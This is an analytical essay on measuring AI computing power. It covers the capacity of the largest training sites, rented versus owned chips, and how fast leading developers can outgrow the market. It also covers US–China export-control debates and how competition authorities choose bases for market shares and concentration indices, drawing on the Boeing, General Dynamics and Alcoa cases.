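The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave them idle. Even within a single server, the links between chips are much slower than memory. Eight B200s can read 64 terabytes per second from their own memory but exchange only 14.4 terabytes per second with one another, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. The capacity of the largest single sites is therefore a better measure of training ability than a national total.

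The table applies the training formula to several sites, using capacities from Epoch AI and its site directory. The last column assumes 40% utilisation, with the whole site used for one training run.

| Site | Date | H100e | Days to train Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Papillion | August 2024 | 80,000 | 181 |
| Colossus 1 | February 2025 | 200,000 | 72 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | January 2026 | 130,000 | 111 |
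| Stargate Abilene | May 2026 | 510,000 | 28 |
| Colossus 2 | June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 13 |
| Huawei Horinger | August 2026 | 81,000 | 179 |

Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. When its third AI building opened in August 2026, it reached about the size that Google's Papillion site had two years earlier, when Papillion was the world's largest. Alibaba's Zhangbei site, also in China, is larger than Horinger, at 12% of Colossus 2. Horinger's percentage also depends on the estimate used for Colossus 2. One Epoch AI page puts that site's IT power at 1,246 MW instead of 946 MW, which would lower Horinger's figure to between 5 and 6% if the chips are the same.

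Huawei could in principle train a model of Grok 4's size at Horinger in six months. That assumes fast links between all the buildings, which Epoch AI's definition of a data centre doesn't require. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the newest building added 40,000 H100e, so training in that building alone would take a year. A run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, closer to what the trend suggests for late 2026, would take about 80 days at Colossus 2 and nearly three years at Horinger.

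A lack of electricity doesn't explain Horinger's small size. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* summarises Epoch AI's evidence, which includes a substation with a capacity of 304 MW, although the computing equipment needs only about 170 MW. Epoch AI concludes that chips are the main constraint on Chinese data centres. The chips also do less computing per watt than Nvidia's latest models, which are about 2.5 times as efficient.

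The capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, which is faster than the world's stock has grown. The largest site had about 2% of the running stock at the end of 2024 and about 3.5% by the autumn of 2026. A country's share of the total can therefore stay the same while its developers fall further behind in the size of training run they can do at one site.

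Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that a data centre isn't necessarily devoted to a single training run. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, for example, lists three users of that site: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. The 13 days in the table are a minimum that none of the three could reach without taking over the others' chips.

### Training on rented chips

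Most frontier developers don't own their chips, so the stock has to be divided by user rather than by owner to show who can train. Anthropic, for example, rents Colossus 1 from SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the data center's capacity at 276,000 H100e. At that capacity, a training run of Grok 4's size would take about 52 days.

The company that holds the chips still influences who can train frontier models, because it decides how much capacity to rent out and to whom. Google could give Google DeepMind the chips it now rents to Anthropic, but only as the contracts expire.

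Long contracts also limit what a developer can do with money alone. Epoch AI notes that cloud customers have already committed to much of the world's rented computing power for years ahead. A developer that suddenly wants 300,000 connected chips has to buy out another user or wait for a new site. Colossus 1 became available to Anthropic because its owner was unusually willing to give up a complete site.

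For a single 90-day training run, renting chips for a year is as good as owning them. Ownership matters more over several years because a renter may lose the capacity.

### When most of the stock is new

The strongest argument for using annual sales is that most of the installed computing power is new. Assuming chips start running a quarter after sale, those that started during 2025 provided 69% of the computing power in operation at the end of the year.

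OpenAI's capacity was even newer. It grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e in 2025, so the company had held 78% of its December computing power for less than a year. OpenAI's share of the world's running stock rose from 8% to 11%.

Orders and contracts are a better guide to the next two years than the installed stock. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and forecast internally that its capacity would reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. If OpenAI reaches 5.5 GW and the capacity it adds is as efficient as B200s, it would have about 6 million H100e, or roughly 14% of the computing power in operation by then. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic signed large expansions with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier.

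None of this capacity counts towards the stock until it is running, and some of it will be late. This makes stock figures more reliable, but if the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips now running will provide only about 15% of the world's AI computing power in two years.

### How long the leading developers can outgrow the market

A developer can gain computing power by taking over chips that someone else was using or by getting newly made ones. Taking over chips requires no increase in production, but it works only while other users have chips to give up. Epoch AI calls the room left for such gains "headroom" and has estimated how long it could last.

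Epoch AI's example starts with two developers, in effect OpenAI and Anthropic, that together use 20% of the world's stock. Their computing power grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's triples. Their share after t years is:

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

The two developers' combined share of the world's chips doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After another seven months, they would need every chip in the world. Well before that, their growth would have to slow to the growth rate of the world's stock.

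The result depends heavily on the growth rates, which come from only two or three years of data. The table varies them, and its fourth row uses a slower rate for the developers, based on OpenAI's forecast. If "low double-digit" in that forecast means 12 GW at the end of 2027, OpenAI's power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year and its computing power perhaps 3.3-fold.

| Starting share | Developers' growth per year | World's growth per year | Share after five years | Years until they need every chip |
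| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4× | 3× | 84% | 5.6 |
| 15% | 4× | 3× | 63% | 6.6 |
| 20% | 4× | 2.6× | Limit reached | 3.7 |
| 20% | 3.3× | 2.6× | 66% | 6.8 |
| 38% (five developers) | 4× | 3× | Limit reached | 3.4 |

A lower starting share delays the limit by only one year. Slower growth in the world's stock matters more, and the stock grew more slowly in the year to mid-2026 than in 2025. The last row starts from the combined share of the five leading developers at the end of 2025. If all five grew as fast as OpenAI has, they would reach the limit in the spring of 2029.

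In practice the limit would take effect earlier. Other users won't give up all their chips, because Meta and Google earn most of their money from advertising systems that also run on accelerators. The remaining chips would become more expensive as the developers took more.

Once the headroom is gone, developers can grow only as fast as new chips add to the stock. To keep growing fourfold a year, they would need the chip industry to grow fourfold a year too. Buyers got 49% more performance per dollar each year from 2023 to 2025, so spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI puts annual capital spending on AI at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, or about 1% of world economic output. At 2.7-fold growth, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

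Progress would continue even if computing power grew more slowly. With flat spending, the stock would still grow for years, and each new generation of chips would do more for the same money.

Financing could also slow growth before the headroom runs out, but the evidence is mixed. In June 2026, Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI found that capital spending by the five hyperscalers was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Two months later, her colleague Campbell Hutcheson studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers.

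### Stocks and flows in the debate on export controls

Jensen Huang, whose company would profit from selling more chips to China, argues that the country already has enough computing power to build frontier AI. In an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he called AI "a parallel computing problem" and asked why China couldn't connect four or ten times as many weaker chips. His argument relies on China's installed stock of chips and assumes that only their total computing power matters.

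Corvino compares two imaginary countries that have 2 million H100e each. "Nvidiana" has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, in a few well-connected data centres. "Huaweiopolis" has 7 million chips, most of them weak and spread over many sites. He concludes that only Nvidiana can train the next generation of frontier models, because Huaweiopolis lacks fast number formats, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth.

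The point about networks is the strongest of the three. The point about memory doesn't fit his example very well. He describes most of Huaweiopolis's chips as older models like the H20, which has more memory bandwidth than an H100. If 6 million of the 7 million chips were H20s, Huaweiopolis would have about four times as much memory bandwidth as Nvidiana. Huaweiopolis could then be better than Nvidiana at some kinds of inference and still be unable to train a frontier model.

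In *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, Liao agrees with Huang that analysts should judge Huawei by complete systems, because larger groups of linked chips, shared memory and optical networks can make up for weak individual chips. Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers can train large models this way. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If those were Ascend 910Cs at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a quarter of Grok 4's training compute. That would be an achievement on domestic hardware, but well behind the frontier.

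In a December 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on competition with China, suggested capping China's total AI computing power at 10% of US capacity. Whether China is already over that limit depends on whether chips are counted by location or by owner. About 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 is located in China and 72% in the United States, which puts China at 14% of the US level. Counting only official purchases, Chinese companies owned 5.4% at the end of 2025 and American companies owned 78%, which puts China at 7%. Counted by owner, the cap would have left room for roughly half a million more H200s. The cap would also rise every year with the American stock.

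Other supporters of export controls argue mainly from flows of new chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), calculates that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would supply 3 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025. The CFR article also claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That claim is too strong if the increase is measured from Huawei's 2025 sales. By Epoch AI's figures, 100 times those sales would be 53 million H100e, about what Nvidia would sell in 2027 if its sales grew 2.5-fold a year.

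The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that exports reduce the supply of chips to American buyers. Nvidia's H200 uses the same manufacturing capacity as its newer chips, so each H200 made for China displaces a more powerful chip. IFP concludes that the United States loses more computing power than China gains. This holds only while manufacturing capacity is the bottleneck. If American buyers ran short of electricity or money first, the exported chips would displace less computing power.

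Chip quality matters as well as quantity. In another analysis, IFP argues that H200s would let Chinese laboratories build supercomputers that perform about as well as the best American ones, though training would cost roughly 50% more. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China before it reportedly moved capacity to its next generation. Connected at one site, those H200s would have three times the capacity of Horinger and could train Grok 4 in 58 days.

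Two compatible forecasts give different pictures of how fast China's own production can grow, because SemiAnalysis counts dies and Epoch AI counts finished computing power. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But a die needs high-bandwidth memory to work as an accelerator, and Epoch AI expects memory to limit Huawei's production. It estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, giving it about 100 times as much computing power in total. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, it would have as much memory as Nvidia but still produce only a ninth of the computing power.

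China's use of rented chips could also grow quickly. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account of an IFP study, puts China's access at 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027. Chips abroad would supply about 1 million of the 2026 total and 2.8 million of the 2027 total. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how Chinese companies use this capacity unless it makes cloud providers identify their customers.

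The IFP study also suggests that total computing power can understate the US lead in computing power for training. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, compared with seven times as much in total, counted by location. Yet the study finds that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. IFP attributes this partly to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, possibly a competitor's. The stock is therefore a better guide to who can do the largest training runs than to who will have good models. In testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers and companies put more emphasis on efficient models and wide adoption, partly because they lack large-scale computing power.

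### Who can train now, and who in two years

The right measure of who can train a frontier model today is the installed stock by user, in H100e, excluding unsuitable chips. An analyst should then check how much of that stock is connected at one site and how much the developer could divert from experiments and customers. At the end of 2025, all five leading American developers had several times the 160,000 H100e in the Grok 4 example. The differences between their totals therefore mattered less for whether they could do such a run than for how many they could do and how much other work they would have to interrupt.

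The flow of chips to developers is a better guide than the installed stock to who will be able to train frontier models in two years. Sellers' revenue shares are as unhelpful for predicting this as they are for showing who can train such models now. The best evidence comes from orders, rental contracts and construction sites. Builders can turn empty land into a working AI data centre in less than two years, so satellite images already show some of the sites where developers will train in 2028. Meta's Hyperion site had no computing power in operation in 2026, so a table of the installed stock lists it as zero, but Epoch AI projects that it will have 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028, more than three times as much as Colossus 2 has now.

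Horinger should reach 141,000 H100e by February 2028, still too few to train Grok 4 in 90 days. Whether a Chinese developer can do a frontier training run by then depends mostly on whether it can get more chips by importing them under licence, smuggling them or renting them from foreign owners.

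## Choosing a basis for questions about competition

Competition authorities calculate market shares to help judge whether a company could raise prices or shut out rivals. The European Commission, the EU's competition authority, generally bases shares on sales over one year and usually collects at least three years of data, according to its 2024 notice on market definition. For AI hardware, that means using annual chip sales rather than the installed stock.

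### Why authorities start from recent sales

Recent sales show which suppliers customers are choosing at current prices. The installed stock also includes chips bought years ago, sometimes from suppliers that have since fallen behind.

The European Commission's 2024 notice lists other measures for markets where sales give an incomplete picture. The Commission may look at fleets in transport, reserves in mining, or capacity, "in particular for markets characterised by the strategic importance of capacity". The 1997 notice it replaced had a shorter list that included "units of fleet as in aerospace, or the reserves held" by mining companies.

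The Commission usually counts only sales to third parties (merchant sales), so it would normally leave out chips that a company makes for itself. It starts from the value of sales but may also use volumes, because value can understate the position of a supplier that wins many customers with low prices. If it did count Google's TPUs, their share would depend heavily on the measure used. In the first nine months of 2025, they made up 7% of the main suppliers' sales in dollars but 20% in computing power.

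The Commission uses longer periods in markets with large, irregular orders. For example, it has calculated shares of gas turbine sales over five and ten years. A ten-year share is still a share of a flow, because it counts every turbine sold in those years, whether or not it still runs.

Wind turbines are a closer parallel to chips. When Siemens and Gamesa merged their wind businesses, the Commission preferred to count contracts awarded rather than turbines installed, because turbines are installed some time after the contract is won. The installed stock of chips has the same weakness as a measure of sellers, since it leaves out their most recent sales.

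Authorities don't decide cases on shares alone. Mondaq's *Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission's April 2026 draft still treats market shares as an important but not decisive indicator of market power.

### Orders and fleets in the aircraft industry

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30 July 1997 declaring a concentration compatible* (1997) deals with Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas and gives shares on both bases. The Commission counted only one other maker of large passenger jets, Airbus, as a competitor.

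| Worldwide share | Boeing | McDonnell Douglas | Airbus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order backlog by value, end of 1996 | 64% | 6% | 30% |
| Aircraft in service | 60% | 24% | 14% |

An order backlog consists of aircraft that airlines have ordered but not yet received. It is a stock, counted at a given date, but it measures future sales. McDonnell Douglas had about a quarter of the aircraft in service but very few new orders, and its share of the backlog had fallen from about 19% in 1988. The fleet still reflected its earlier success because jets can fly for more than 20 years. The Commission treated the backlog as the best indicator and concluded that McDonnell Douglas was no longer a real force on its own.

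Nvidia's share differs much less between the two bases. It was 65% of the computing power sold in the first nine months of 2025 and 67% of cumulative sales, because most of the chips sold so far were sold recently, when the market was similar.

The Commission still used the fleet as evidence of Boeing's strength. Airlines save on spare parts and crew training when their aircraft are alike, so they may choose Boeing even when a competitor is cheaper. Software could give Nvidia a similar advantage, because developers have written code for the GPUs they already use. A large installed base can therefore help a seller win orders, even though it is a poor measure of how many the seller is winning now.

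### General Dynamics and the coal that was already promised

In *United States v. General Dynamics Corp* (1974), a United States Supreme Court case, the government challenged a coal company's takeover of another producer, United Electric. The government relied mainly on past production figures, which showed that a few companies dominated certain regional markets. According to CaseBriefsCo's *United States v. General Dynamics Corp*, the number of producers in the wider coal region had also fallen from 144 to 39, although the court attributed this to changes in the demand for coal.

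The Supreme Court ruled against the government. LexPlug's *United States v. General Dynamics Corporation* explains that long-term contracts had come to dominate the industry, so a company's output showed how well it had competed for contracts in the past. To win new ones, it needed coal that it hadn't yet promised to anyone. United Electric had used up or committed nearly all its reserves, so its share of production greatly overstated its ability to compete.

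The court replaced a flow with a stock, but it used only part of the stock. Total reserves would also have overstated United Electric's strength, because they included coal that the company had to deliver to existing customers.

### Alcoa and the share that ran from 33% to 90%

In *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1945), a US appeals court decided whether Alcoa had a monopoly in aluminium ingot. Alcoa was the only American producer of new ingot, but it competed with imports and with ingot made from recycled scrap. It also turned much of its ingot into finished products instead of selling it.

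The court considered three ways to calculate Alcoa's share. The quantities in this table are invented to reproduce the court's percentages. Alcoa makes 90 units of ingot and uses 65 of them itself. Importers supply 10 units and recyclers supply 41.

| What the share counts | Calculation | Alcoa's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All new ingot, without recycled metal | 90 / (90 + 10) | 90% |
| All new ingot and recycled metal | 90 / (90 + 10 + 41) | 64% |
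| Only ingot offered for sale, and recycled metal | 25 / (25 + 10 + 41) | 33% |

Judge Learned Hand wrote that a 90% share was enough for a monopoly, that 64% was doubtful and that 33% was certainly not enough, so the verdict depended on what the total included. He counted the ingot that Alcoa used itself, because every product made from it reduced the demand for ingot from others. He left out recycled metal because Alcoa had originally produced most of it and could allow for the future supply of scrap when it decided how much new metal to make.

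### What carries over to chips

The lesson of General Dynamics applies most directly to cloud companies. Suppose cloud company A has 800,000 H100e and has promised 90% of it to customers for several years, while company B has 200,000 H100e and has promised half. A holds 80% of their combined computing power but only 44% of what they can offer new customers, because it has 80,000 H100e uncommitted and B has 100,000.

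Customers don't use up chips as they do coal. When A's contracts end, it will have 720,000 H100e to rent out again, less any chips it has retired, so its total stock is a reasonable guide to its position then.

A chip seller can't supply chips it has already sold, so its nearest equivalent of uncommitted reserves is the manufacturing capacity it can still obtain. Akimitsu reports that TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, and that three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory. A seller that has reserved neither packaging capacity nor memory can't expand quickly, regardless of its recent sales.

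In-house chips raise the same question as the Alcoa case, which is whether to count what a company makes for its own use. Counting it raised Alcoa's share because Alcoa used its own product. It lowers Nvidia's share of the dollars, from 87% to 79% in the first nine months of 2025, because Nvidia sells its chips and two of its large customers, Google and Amazon, make chips for themselves.

Hand's reason for counting own use applies to TPUs, because each one Google installs can replace a GPU it might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But a buyer that can't obtain TPUs can't use them to resist a price increase, so Nvidia's lower share when TPUs are counted may understate its power over that buyer. The distinction is becoming less sharp now that Anthropic has ordered TPUs.

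Existing chips compete with new ones, as recycled metal did in the Alcoa case. A developer that finds new GPUs too expensive can buy used ones or rent an older model. This limits what Nvidia can charge, but only to the extent that old chips are available and can do the same work. In the aircraft case, the European Commission left second-hand jets out of the market because large airlines couldn't get enough suitable ones, and because used jets could meet only a fraction of growing demand.

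The same reasoning applies even more strongly to chips. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, suppliers will sell about 33 million H100e in 2026. Only an estimated 9 million H100e were available to rent at the end of 2025, and many of those were already under contract. If growth slowed, existing chips would restrain prices more.

### How concentrated the sellers are

A single company's share doesn't show whether it faces one large rival or twenty small ones. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) covers the whole market by adding the squares of every company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal companies score 4 × 25², or 2,500. The European Commission notes in its merger guidelines that squaring gives more weight to large companies.

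Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally sized companies that would produce the same index value. US authorities treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

For sellers, the shares come from Epoch AI's sales estimates for January to September 2025, corrected for Amazon. In H100e, Nvidia had 64.8%, Google 20.2%, Amazon 5.6%, AMD 5.1% and Huawei 4.3%:

64.8² + 20.2² + 5.6² + 5.1² + 4.3² ≈ 4,700

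That is as concentrated as a market with about two equal sellers. Nvidia's share alone contributes 4,200 points to the index. The index was probably slightly lower for the whole of 2025, since Nvidia sold about 62% of that year's computing power.

| Sellers' index | Five main suppliers | Without Google and Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dollars | 6,350 | 7,600 |
| H100e | 4,700 | 7,700 |
| Number of chips | 3,250 | 6,400 |

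All six results are far above 1,800, so the market is highly concentrated by any of these measures. But the unit matters much more when in-house chips are included. For all five suppliers, the index is almost twice as high in dollars as in chips, because Google and Amazon supply many chips at a low cost.

Including the makers that Epoch AI doesn't track could lower the index. Epoch AI's estimate of their size implies that they had at most about 10% of the year's sales. If they had 10% and were all small, the index in H100e would fall from 4,700 to 3,800.

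Using cumulative sales would barely change the result. It would raise Nvidia's share by about two percentage points and its part of the index by roughly 270 points.

### How concentrated the holders are

The index for holders uses the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's published text gives only a combined figure for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, so their separate shares here are estimates. These estimates start from each company's purchases of Nvidia and AMD chips, plus Amazon's Trainiums.

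| Holder | Share of cumulative sales | Square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 18.5% | 342 |
| Amazon | 12% | 144 |
| Meta | 11.5% | 132 |
| CoreWeave | 4.3% | 18 |
| Oracle | 4% | 16 |
| xAI | 2.8% | 8 |
| Total for named holders | 78% | 1,285 |

The uncertain split between Microsoft and Amazon has little effect. If they held equal amounts, the index would fall by only about 20 points.

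The remaining 22% is harder to handle. Chinese companies held 5.5%, and all other holders held 16.5%. Akimitsu deals with groups like these by keeping them in the total but leaving out their squares, which amounts to assuming that each consists of many tiny companies. This gives a lower limit of 1,285. Treating each group as a single company gives an upper limit:

1,285 + 5.5² + 16.5² ≈ 1,590

Even the upper limit is below 1,800, and it is unrealistic because the larger group includes dozens of cloud companies. If no company in either group held more than xAI did, the index would be at most about 1,350, equivalent to between seven and eight equal holders.

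Errors in the estimates of Nvidia's total sales affect these shares less than one might expect because, as Epoch AI points out, the uncertainty in different companies' holdings is partly shared. If Nvidia sold more chips than estimated, all its large customers probably hold more too.

Akimitsu's own index for cloud companies is 1,410, which falls between the two limits. But it uses revenue from all cloud services as a substitute for installed computing capacity, and it leaves out Meta's holding because Meta has no cloud business.

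The sellers' index of 4,700 measures how concentrated the supply of chips is, and the holders' index of roughly 1,300 measures how concentrated control of the installed chips is. Their average, about 3,000, describes neither market. If AMD bought another chip maker, only the sellers' index would rise, whereas a merger of two cloud companies would raise only the holders' index.

The choice between annual and cumulative figures also accounts for little of the difference between the two results. It changes the sellers' index by a few hundred points, while measuring holders instead of sellers lowers the index by more than 3,000.

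### How a merger changes the index

When companies with shares a and b merge, the index rises by:

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas would have added 2 × 64 × 6 = 768 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index based on the order backlog, and 2 × 60 × 24 = 2,880 points based on the fleet. An authority that used the fleet would have calculated an increase in concentration almost four times as large.

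Under the 2023 US Merger Guidelines, the authorities presume a merger is unlawful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market (JD Supra, *What You Need to Know*). Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), which covers the third quarter of that year, still refers to these guidelines as current.

Suppose CoreWeave and Oracle, which have about 0.85 million and 0.8 million H100e, merged. They have 4.3% and 4% of the 20 million H100e sold, so the index for all holders would rise by only 34 points. But a customer looking for a cloud provider can't rent the chips that Meta keeps for itself. The two companies have 9.4% and 8.9% of the 9 million H100e available to rent, and on this basis the index would rise by 168 points.

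The merger would therefore stay below the 100-point limit on one basis and exceed it on the other. Exceeding the limit would not be enough to meet the full test. The merged company would have only 18% of the rental market, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon don't publish how many chips they rent out, so outsiders can't calculate whether the index is above 1,800.

### Which basis suits which question

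| Question | Basis | Unit | Adjustments | Commonest error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can a seller raise its prices? | Latest year's sales to outside buyers | Dollars, with H100e as a check | Leave out networking revenue; show the result with and without in-house chips | Assuming that every buyer can switch to in-house chips |
| Can a new chip maker enter? | New orders and the manufacturing capacity it has secured | H100e per year | Check memory, packaging and software | Judging the newcomer by its share of the installed stock |
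| Would a merger of cloud companies reduce competition? | Running chips available to rent, and recent contracts | H100e | Separate committed from free capacity; count re-rented chips once | Including chips that their owners don't rent out |
| Who controls computing capacity? | Installed stock, by holder and by user | H100e | Allow for chips not yet running, retired or resold | Using sellers' shares |
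| What did an export rule change? | Deliveries before and after the rule, then the stock in use | H100e | Add domestic production, smuggling and chips rented abroad | Treating lower sales as a smaller stock |

A newcomer's share of the stock is low at first even if it competes well. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, a company that wins 10% of the market in its first year has 6% of cumulative sales. With 1.5-fold growth, it has 3.3%.

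Nvidia's sales in China show the error in the last row. The computing power of the export models it sold there fell by 44% between 2024 and 2025, but cumulative sales of those models rose by 27%. A rule that blocks new sales can slow the growth of a country's stock, but it doesn't remove any chips. To find the rule's effect, an analyst also has to estimate what Nvidia would have sold without it.

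### What a quoted share has to state

Readers can check a company's share only if they can reproduce both the company's figure and the total. The source therefore has to state whether the company is counted as a seller, holder or user, which chips and places the total covers, and which unit and dates it uses. For a share of the installed stock, it should also state whether the total includes chips that are retired or not yet running.

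One example of a share stated with its basis is "From January to September 2025, Nvidia supplied 65% of the computing power that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Huawei and AMD delivered worldwide, measured in H100e by peak 8-bit operations." A reader who is also given the source, Epoch AI's January 2026 table with the later correction for Amazon, can check the share by dividing Nvidia's 5.97 million H100e by the total of 9.2 million. The edition matters because later revisions change the figures for past quarters.

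An estimated share should also come with a range, or at least the main assumption behind it. The estimate that Google holds 25% of the stock is based on the assumption that Google kept every TPU delivered by the end of 2025. Readers who know this can correct the figure if evidence appears that Google sold some TPUs to outsiders before then.
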